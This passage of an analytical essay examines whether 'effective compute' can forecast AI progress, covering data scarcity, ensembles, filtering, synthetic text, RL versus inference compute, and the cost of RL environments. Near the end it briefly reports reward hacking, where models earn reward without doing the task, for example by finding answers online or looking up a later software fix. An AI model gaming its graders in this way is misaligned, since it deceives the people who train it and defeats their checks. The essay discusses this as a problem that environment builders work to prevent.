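D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that R*, the constant that determines how quickly repeated text loses its value, is about 15. At that value, four passes over 1 trillion unique tokens are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, and 40 passes are worth about 14.9 trillion. Going from four passes to 40 takes ten times the compute and provides about four times the effective text. Unlimited passes would be worth 16 trillion fresh tokens, only about 7% more than 40 passes.

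The estimate for four passes is much more reliable than the limit. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to their own models, and again to the 2023 runs with looser rules about which ones to leave out:

| Source of R* | R* | 4 passes | 40 passes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 15 | 3.7 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Lovelace and colleagues, ordinary settings | 7.8 | 3.5 trillion | 8.7 trillion | 8.8 trillion |
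| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 3.7 trillion | 14.1 trillion | 15.0 trillion |
| The 2023 runs, refitted | 23.8 | 3.8 trillion | 20.2 trillion | 24.8 trillion |

Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise the training text.

A more basic problem is that the formula never lets repetition do harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but left it out of the formula, because they expected that suitable settings could prevent it. Lovelace and colleagues instead count repeated tokens as fresh ones and add a penalty to the loss. The simplest version is:

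penalty = P × R × N/U

The penalty is larger for bigger models and for smaller collections of text. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, their constants imply that four passes reduce the loss by 0.25 compared with a single pass, while sixteen passes reduce it by only 0.14. With ten times the usual weight decay, P falls by about 70%. Four passes then reduce the loss by 0.23 and sixteen by 0.26, so the extra twelve passes lower it by only 0.03.

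Their test runs show the same effect. With 250 million unique tokens and ordinary weight decay, increasing compute from 3e18 to 1e19 FLOP lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 23.4 to 23.1. With strong weight decay, the same increase lowered it from 22.9 to 20.3.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text without fitting a formula. They trained models of each size on different amounts of fresh text, then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a run on repeated text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula would put the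 halving at about 25 passes.

Chai and Xiong's fit also implies a limit on useful compute. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest loss comes from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the data. Increasing either the model's size or the number of passes beyond that raises the loss.

### Training methods designed for scarce text

That limit applies to the single training method that Chai and Xiong used. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens but any method and any amount of compute. Using ordinary weight decay, they tuned the model size and number of passes and reached a best loss of 3.75. They then tuned the weight decay for each model size and found that the largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount. With this tuning, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

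Kim and colleagues did better still with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Models that start from different random settings learn somewhat different things from the same text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimate that a developer could approach a loss of 3.17 by increasing both the number of models and the size of each.

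The ordinary method would need 2.29 times as much text to match the single-model limit and 5.17 times as much to match the ensemble limit. Both figures rely on extrapolating to infinite compute. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the ordinary method with 3.75 times as much text. The ordinary method already used repetition, so these gains come on top of it and shouldn't be compared directly with Muennighoff and colleagues' 16-fold limit.

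An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a developer can train a single model on a mix of the original text and text that the ensemble generates. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble eight times its size.

Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency on mathematics. They trained eight copies of an existing model on 4 billion tokens of maths text. Combined as an ensemble, the copies averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the dataset. The comparison favours the ensemble, because the 73-billion-token model used the dataset's original training settings and did not benefit from a smaller batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates). Reducing the batch size raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from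 30.6% to 34.5%.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) turned these ideas into rules for dividing a compute budget. On 100 million tokens, a method based on Lovelace and colleagues' work reached its lowest loss of 3.35 at 1e19 FLOP and got worse with more compute. Their own method reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. Under their rules, the size of each model and the number of passes stop increasing beyond a certain budget, and nearly all further compute goes into adding models to the ensemble.

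So better methods can make extra compute useful again after it has stopped helping, which supports the view that developers can work around a shortage of new text. But the gains are small for the amount of compute required. At 20 tokens per parameter, a single pass over 100 million tokens takes about 3e15 FLOP. Baron and colleagues' largest budget was more than 30,000 times that, and the last tenfold increase reduced the loss by about 0.07.

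The lowest loss that extra compute can reach still depends on the amount of text. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that this limit fell with more text. Their fits suggest that it would approach about 1.9 with unlimited text, far below the 3.17 for 200 million tokens. They predict that the fivefold gain would stay about the same for much larger collections. If so, it would only postpone a shortage of text. A developer that follows the Chinchilla advice and quadruples its compute each year needs twice as much text each year, so the delay would be a little over two years.

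### Learning from text that developers throw away

Developers discard most of the text they collect from the web. The DCLM-Baseline dataset, for example, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026) tested whether heavy filtering still makes sense when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes and measured the models' loss on three cleaner collections of text.

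The unfiltered text was the worst choice when compute was low, but for models with at least 330 million parameters it eventually beat all five filtered versions. A small model seems to use up its limited capacity on junk, while a large one can learn from the useful parts without being harmed much by the rest. Mohri and colleagues even added web pages whose words were in random order, and this improved the larger models. Scrambled pages still show which words tend to appear together.

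A filter is therefore another scale-dependent improvement, and its compute-equivalent gain drops below 1 if the developer has enough compute relative to the amount of text it has collected. The more text there is, the more compute it takes for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from samples of up to 10 billion tokens and estimated that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl would beat training on the output of one standard filter at about 1e30 FLOP. They put today's largest pretraining runs at about 5e26 FLOP, or 2,000 times less. The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in text, so the true figure could be very different. It also assumes that the text is mostly accurate, because a large model that reads the same false claim often enough will learn it.

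*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares mixtures of filtered and unfiltered text. It finds that training on fresh unfiltered text worked better than repeating strictly filtered text, but that an option between the two would probably be best. It also finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than ordinary ones when text is repeated. Muennighoff, Kim and their colleagues trained ordinary models, so their results may overstate how much repetition would help the many leading developers that now use mixture-of-experts models.

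Text of a different kind can help too. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to a limited collection of ordinary text could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on language tasks.

### Having models write more text

A developer can have one model rewrite a page in several styles for another to train on, instead of repeating the same page four times. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that generates new text from a limited collection. Its output provided 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the collection, and three times as many as the best earlier method of rephrasing web pages.

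The gains from synthetic text have limits. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments. In one, which included more than a thousand models, the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, and models trained on rephrased text alone did worse than those trained on natural text. In another, the benefit of generated maths text levelled off at about 300 billion tokens.

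It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from compute, because an outside model used to rewrite a developer's text may add facts and phrasing from its own, much larger training data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) extends Kim and colleagues' experiments to generated text but uses such a model, so its results don't show what a developer could achieve with only the original text.

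Some experiments avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, had it generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on both. The second model was better than the first, although neither had access to any other text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* also cites a study in which a 3-billion-parameter model benefited from text generated by a system trained only on the original collection. In these cases compute did replace text, presumably because the first model had not learned everything it could from its text. Neither method could add facts missing from the original text.

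### How long the supply could last

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that the effective stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's announcement of the paper gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends at the time continued, developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. The estimate includes only text good enough for training. It already allows for several passes over that text, so multiplying it by four to account for repetition would count the repetition twice.

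The amount of compute developers can use before this text runs out depends on how many tokens they train on per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using about 2.7e28 FLOP. But developers often train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Mohri and colleagues use a ratio of 600, based on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, the text would run out at about 9e26 FLOP, less than twice their estimate for the largest pretraining runs today.

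In the second case, the developer could train a larger model on the same text. This would reduce the loss, but the model would cost more to run. A forecaster who looks only at training compute would miss that cost, which could limit how much work the model does.

None of this applies to private text or to the recordings of work that Reed thinks are missing. Developers might also obtain text that is more useful for training than ordinary human writing, for example by having automated researchers write it.

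### Whether past progress came from data or algorithms

If most of the past growth in the effective compute multiplier came from better data, forecasters can't expect that growth to continue just because researchers keep having good ideas.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress has come from better training data. He points out that the Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much more closely matched to the tasks that people test. He also expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on data like GPT-3's would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, even if it had enough of that data for its size.

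Millidge compares the newer models to a child whose parents have prepared them for an exam since birth. Llama 2 would probably still do better than them on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. If he is right, the compute-equivalent gain from Qwen3's data is very large for maths but may be below 1 for old forum posts, so the measured gain partly depends on which abilities people choose to test.

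He admits that his case rests mostly on experience. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, finds the case plausible but isn't sure the numbers support it, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still found very fast progress.

Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same compute. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to the carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets, with between 1e17 and 1e19 FLOP.

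Models trained on different datasets can't be compared fairly by their loss on one of those datasets, so the researchers used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 1e19 FLOP, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 were worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and improvements in recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a factor of only about 3 for better datasets, but they were trying to explain progress in loss, and better data probably improves benchmark scores more than it improves loss.

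The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16e18 FLOP and checked whether the two kinds of improvement depended on each other. They fitted a simple sum:

score = average + recipe effect + dataset effect

This explained 88% of the variation in scores. The rest came from noise and from any tendency of particular recipes to work better with particular datasets.

A simple sum is what a forecaster who uses effective compute would hope to see. Suppose that scores rise by the same number of points each time compute doubles. An improvement that adds a fixed number of points then has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed amount. If better data adds as many points under every recipe, its multiplier doesn't depend on the recipe, and the forecaster can write:

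E = recipe multiplier × data multiplier × C

If a dataset helped only with certain recipes, the forecaster would need a separate multiplier for every combination.

However, another of the experiment's results fits this picture less well. If the two multipliers were independent, combining the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data should give a gain of 3.7 × 12.0, or about 44-fold, over the 2019 versions. The researchers measured the combined gain directly and found growth of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Noise may explain some of the difference, or scores may not rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. But the improvements may also overlap, and a sum that explains 88% of the variation across the whole grid could still be wrong about the combination forecasters care about most.

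The experiment also provides little evidence about a shortage of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1e19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText, the smallest dataset, has about 9 billion. The researchers therefore measured the benefit of better text when they had enough of it, and didn't test whether compute could replace missing text.

They also couldn't test whether two models with the same effective compute have the same abilities, because they used an average score. One of their results suggests that the choice of benchmark mattered. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because the benchmarks mostly used ordinary English prose, so much of the Pile's content didn't help. Tests of medicine or programming might have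 reversed the order.

The balance between data and recipes could be very different for the largest models, which use tens of millions of times more compute. Many recipe improvements since 2019 were designed to keep large training runs stable or to handle long documents, and have little effect on a small model. Without them, a developer might not be able to use 1e26 FLOP at all, which a comparison at 1e19 FLOP can't show. Better data may also help less, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models gain less from careful filtering and can eventually do better without it.

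This is a problem for forecasts that extend the past growth of the multiplier. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, so much of the twelvefold gain came from choosing better pages from the same archive. Developers can't keep improving their selection forever, and selection may matter less as their models grow. To keep the multiplier growing at the same rate, they would have to find new sources of text, generate useful text themselves, or make faster progress on algorithms.

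## Whether pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute buy the same abilities

A developer that runs short of new text can also use its spare compute for RL or to let the finished model reason longer. Forecasters who use effective compute add these uses together, as *GATE* does. This works if moving a FLOP from one stage to another has a predictable effect on what the model can do.

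### A small amount of RL after GPT-4o

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which it had trained with RL to work through problems in writing before answering. In a 2025 essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared o1 at its strongest setting with GPT-4o, the ordinary model that OpenAI probably started from. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on MATH Level 5, a set of school competition problems, compared with 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and Epoch AI argues that using the same amount for more pretraining would barely have changed the scores.

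Nobody outside OpenAI could test that alternative, but the arithmetic supports it. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% increase in compute is about 1/24 of a tenfold increase. Even if ten times the pretraining compute added 30 points to a score, 10% more would add just over one point.

The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model o1 came from or how much compute it took, and o1 also wrote much longer answers, so the improvement came from both training and inference compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an open model, improved similarly, going from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition over 8,000 steps of RL. Epoch AI estimates that this RL used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts it at 3.75%.

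Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) expresses the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 as a compute-equivalent gain. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. If o1's extra training used 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's, each FLOP of it raised the score as much as about 80 FLOP of pretraining, though o1's longer answers contributed to that gain.

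On other tasks, RL compute added almost nothing. OpenAI reportedly found that an early version of o1 showed minimal improvement in personal writing and editing. A single index would require one conversion rate for RL compute that holds for every task, but here the rate ranged from about 80 to about zero.

Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark for which Epoch AI had scores for both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. These gains were broader than those from many earlier post-training methods, such as InstructGPT, which gave no gain on many benchmarks in Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey. But benchmarks tend to have short answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on such tasks, so the share of real work on which they do no better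 than ordinary models could be well above 10%.

Ho and Berg's central estimate of the gain for early reasoning models is about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. They warn that a very large gain may correspond to a pretraining run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

In 2025, total training compute became a poor guide to how capable OpenAI's models were. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at useful tasks such as coding and search.

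Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

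According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't spend the saved compute on more RL for GPT-5 because it couldn't scale up post-training quickly enough. It would have needed more experiments, which take time and compute, and more high-quality post-training data, which takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, competitors were releasing better coding models. Epoch AI is reasoning from outside the company, but if it is right, extra compute was a poor substitute for RL data over a period of months.

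In 2024 and 2025, an extra FLOP of RL brought far more benefit than an extra FLOP of pretraining, so developers were not keeping their inputs in balance, which the argument for a single number assumes they do. As a result, a plain sum of FLOP put GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-5.

Such an imbalance can't last if RL keeps growing. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers estimated that reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. A tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training budget only 9% larger if RL starts at 1% of it, but 5.5 times as large if RL starts at half. Epoch AI therefore doubted that this pace could continue for much more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

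### Ceilings on what RL can add

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model improves as RL compute increases. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and they measured the share it solved of 1,000 problems kept out of the training set. Pretraining loss follows a power law, but these scores fitted an S-shaped curve better:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

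R is the share of problems solved after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. M is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

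Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, which determines how rewards alter the model, also raised it by a large margin, as did larger batches, longer reasoning and a larger model. Other choices, such as how to normalise the rewards or how to keep the chips busy between updates, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

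Whether a choice raises the ceiling or improves efficiency depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices, then reversed them one at a time. Most of these versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Higher-precision arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this stronger recipe, though it helped again when they trained a larger one. An analyst therefore can't assume that it will bring the same improvement in every recipe.

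As with any method whose scores level off, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value above the old ceiling. These curves also show what happens just below it. Suppose an old method has a ceiling of 0.52 and a new one has a ceiling of 0.61, while R₀, C_mid and B are the same for both. Solving the formula for C and dividing the old method's compute by the new one's gives:

gain = ((0.61 − R) / (0.52 − R))^(1/B)

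With B equal to 2, close to the value for the final recipe, the gain depends on the target score like this:

| Share of problems solved | Compute-equivalent gain in RL |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 0.51 | 3.2 |
| 0.519 | 9.5 |
| 0.52 or more | none that is finite |

Just below the old ceiling, the gain can be as large as the analyst likes, depending on which score they pick.

Defenders of effective compute can reasonably reply that the ceiling applies to one model and one set of training problems, so a developer that hits it can start again with a larger model. When Khatri and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. A forecaster could then ask how much compute the old method would need across all stages of training, and that figure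 may be finite. But the old method gets there only because pretraining supplies what RL can't. Near the ceiling, an extra FLOP of pretraining may still improve performance when an extra FLOP of RL adds almost nothing.

The benefits of longer reasoning and larger batches also depend on scale. Raising the maximum length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but gave better results later, so a lab that compared the two settings only in short runs would have picked the worse one.

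### The best split between pretraining and RL

Khatri and colleagues left open how pretraining affects the gains from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, which small models can play well enough that researchers can run every training stage many times. They pretrained models to predict moves in human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

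They ran RL from 36 starting points, using models with 20 million to 680 million parameters and different amounts of pretraining. The results fit this law:

R = f(L) + g(N,T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference of 1e20 FLOP. The first term gives the score when C_RL equals C_ref, and it depends only on how well the model predicts human games. On the fitted curve, a model solves 24% of medium-difficulty puzzles at a loss of 0.50 and 30% at 0.48. The second term gives the points added by each tenfold increase in RL compute, which depend on the number of parameters, N, and pretraining tokens, T. A model pretrained on ten times as many tokens gained roughly 1.7 percentage points more from each tenfold increase.

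Pretraining therefore both raises the score and makes RL more productive, so the two stages are complements. The best share of compute for RL grows with the budget. Under the fitted law, it rises from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is. In the actual runs with the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%.

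The score barely changes over a range of compute splits around the best one, which is the most reassuring result for a forecaster. A developer that divides its compute sensibly will get about the same first-attempt score as one that divides it perfectly, so total training compute is nearly enough to predict the score. The law does restore a single index within one family of tasks and one way of scoring.

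The pattern did not hold when Shen and colleagues counted how many puzzles a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. RL improved this score sharply at first for the smallest model, but it did little for larger models and sometimes made their scores slightly worse, so further pretraining was often the better use of compute. If two models solved the same share of puzzles on the first attempt, one because of more pretraining and the other because of more RL, the one with more pretraining would probably solve more puzzles when given 16 attempts.

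The difference can be very large in principle. One model might have a 25% chance of solving each puzzle, while another always solves the same quarter of the puzzles and never solves the rest. Both score 25% with one attempt. If a puzzle counts as solved when any of 16 independent attempts succeeds, the first model scores about 99% and the second still scores 25%.

Shen and colleagues found part of the cause in how RL changed the probabilities of individual moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it made some very unlikely correct moves more likely, but it also made the model more confident in some wrong ones. The model then tends to repeat those wrong moves in all 16 attempts.

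These are small models playing chess, and the law covers only the stretch of RL before scores level off. When Shen and colleagues predicted the results of all the 680-million-parameter runs using only the smaller ones, the typical error was about 5 percentage points. They found the same general pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics, where versions with more pretraining improved faster and reached higher scores after RL.

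### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

A model given 16 attempts uses about 16 times as much inference compute as it does with one. Reasoning models use more inference compute even in a single attempt, because they write so much before they answer. Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tried to separate what RL adds at a given output length from what the extra length adds.

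Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude: Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a trend line. The base model's score lay a little below the line. He attributed that gap to RL and the remaining improvement, along the line, to longer reasoning:

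| Benchmark | Points from RL at the same length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ho and Berg had used the same models and estimated that RL training and inference compute contributed about equally to the gain. They measured the effect of training alone by turning off Sonnet 3.7's extended thinking, but the model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as the base model. Ord's method corrects for this. It still covers only one pair of models, and its straight trend line can't be right close to 0% or 100%, though Ord found that RL also accounted for the smaller part of the gain with an S-shaped curve.

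The percentages depend on the order in which Ord added RL and longer reasoning. Suppose that without RL, the base model would have gained only 2 points on MATH Level 5 from writing 30 times as much. An analyst who added length first would credit 2 points to longer reasoning and 32 to RL. Ord recognises that RL taught the model to use the extra length. His figures are better evidence about how much inference compute the improvement requires than about what caused it. Most of the improvement is available only if the model writes the long answer every time, which on MATH Level 5 took up to 30 times as much inference compute.

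Ord has since argued that RL scales badly as well, and that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that RL's benefit comes largely from longer outputs, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure. Ord took the figure mainly from OpenAI charts that had no numbers on the compute axis, and Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older RL method, though at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's. Epoch AI adds that RL also lets models do tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute.

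The other disagreement is about how long the extra cost lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as smaller models catch up, chips improve and models learn to reason more concisely. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million, at about a third of the total cost despite its higher price per token. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in the price of a given benchmark score. Epoch AI thinks benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained on the outputs of large ones do unusually well on them.

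Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that inference bills can rise because AIs complete larger tasks or because they spend more relative to what a person would cost on the same task. If an AI spends $3 on a task that takes a person an hour and $30 on one that takes ten hours, its bill rises tenfold but its cost relative to the person's stays the same. Redwood Research would reserve the term "inference scaling" for the second case, where an AI does better because its relative spending is higher. It suspects that most progress in 2025 came from AI completing larger tasks at a similar relative cost. The essay's data are invented, so they help clarify what to measure but don't test whether this suspicion is right.

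### Reasoning for longer than in training

Evaluators of the first reasoning models could avoid choosing an inference budget by letting a model reason for longer and longer until its score stopped rising, then reporting that score as its capability.

That only works if the score stops rising. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two cases for a model trained on tasks where it writes at most 100,000 tokens. In the first case, the model improves up to 100,000 tokens in use but gains nothing more from a million. Tillman thinks this was true of o1 and DeepSeek's R1. In the second case, the model keeps improving at a million tokens or even a billion. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation. He believes labs began to master it only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

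A few unusually long training tasks could hide the effect, so Tillman sets the boundary at the 99th percentile, the size at or below which tasks account for 99% of the training compute. He describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is how far past the boundary extra compute still helps, expressed as a multiple of the boundary. The slope is the improvement past the boundary divided by the improvement the earlier trend would predict. If a model gained 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute up to the boundary and gains 5 from the next one, its slope is 0.5. Tillman believes that many ceilings may be somewhere between 1,000 and a million, or may not exist.

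Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training. A score that rises with compute also doesn't prove that a model reasons well at great length. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute-force methods can produce much the same line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, so o1's published results did little to show how far it surpassed those methods.

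If Tillman is right, an evaluator who tests a model on a modest budget may badly underestimate what someone with more money could do with it. He expects this to make testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. Extra compute probably helps most in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can check its progress, so the underestimate would be larger in those fields.

### Capability at a stated budget

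A model whose score keeps rising with inference compute has no single level of capability. Its developer can report what it does with one attempt and 100,000 tokens, or with 16 attempts and a million tokens, and the results will differ even though the trained model is the same. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers note that OpenAI's o3 also did substantially better with tools than without them, although the training compute was the same. Legal thresholds based on training compute don't account for inference compute or tools.

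*GATE* counts 10 to 100 times more inference as 10 times more training. With this exchange rate, capability would still depend on a single compute total if every model gained equally from extra inference on every task. The chess models did not gain equally, since the best use of training compute depended on how many attempts they had. Extra attempts also help only if a person or program can recognise the right answer. A computer can check a thousand attempted proofs and keep the one that works, but choosing between a thousand drafts of a contract still takes a lawyer.

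A forecaster can recover a usable curve by fixing the budget. Redwood Research's comparison with human cost suggests setting the budget relative to what a person would charge, because an employer is unlikely to automate a task if the AI costs more than the person. The curve would then show the share of tasks that AI can do for, say, a tenth of the human price. In METR's formula for that share, the effective compute needed to automate half of all tasks would depend on the budget. At *GATE*'s exchange rates, a budget 100 times larger would reduce that compute by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice, the reduction would be greater for proofs than for contracts, so the budget would also affect the order in which AI becomes able to do different tasks.

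## Whether skills learned by reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks

RL compute belongs in a single total of training compute only if it improves a model on more than the tasks used in training. If training on software fixes also makes a model better at reviewing contracts, forecasters can ignore which tasks the developer chose. Otherwise, someone has to build training tasks for contract work too, and forecasters need to know how quickly that can happen and who will pay for it.

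### How developers build RL tasks

An RL environment consists of the actions a model can take and the surroundings those actions affect, such as a file system or a copy of a website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, usually a program or another model, that scores the attempt. Epoch AI asked 18 people at environment companies and AI labs how they make and use these environments.

A typical coding task starts with a copy of a software project from before someone fixed a particular bug. The model edits the code, and the grader runs the project's tests. In an office task, the model might have to make a table of revenue by region in an imitation of Excel, and the grader would compare the table with a reference answer. One imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

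The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the work. It might find the answer online, or find the fix in a later version of the software project. Builders usually need many rounds of revision to close such loopholes. Any loophole they miss also hinders transfer, because a trick for fooling one grader is no use in a real job.

Tasks also have to match the model's ability. Common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing from a task if the attempts all fail or all succeed. If a model makes 64 attempts with a 2% chance of success each time, it has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 0.1% chance each time, that falls to 6%. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and a developer might drop a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

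A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful for training as models improve. Training on it may help a weak model as much as a lot of extra compute would, but barely help a strong one, so an analyst can't give it a fixed compute multiplier.

### What the tasks cost

Epoch AI's interviewees and the research firm SemiAnalysis give these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
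| A copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supply contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell environments and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would cost $6 million, which is a small sum for OpenAI.

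The compute for training on a task can cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example in which a model makes 64 attempts, each using half a million tokens at $15 per million:

0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480

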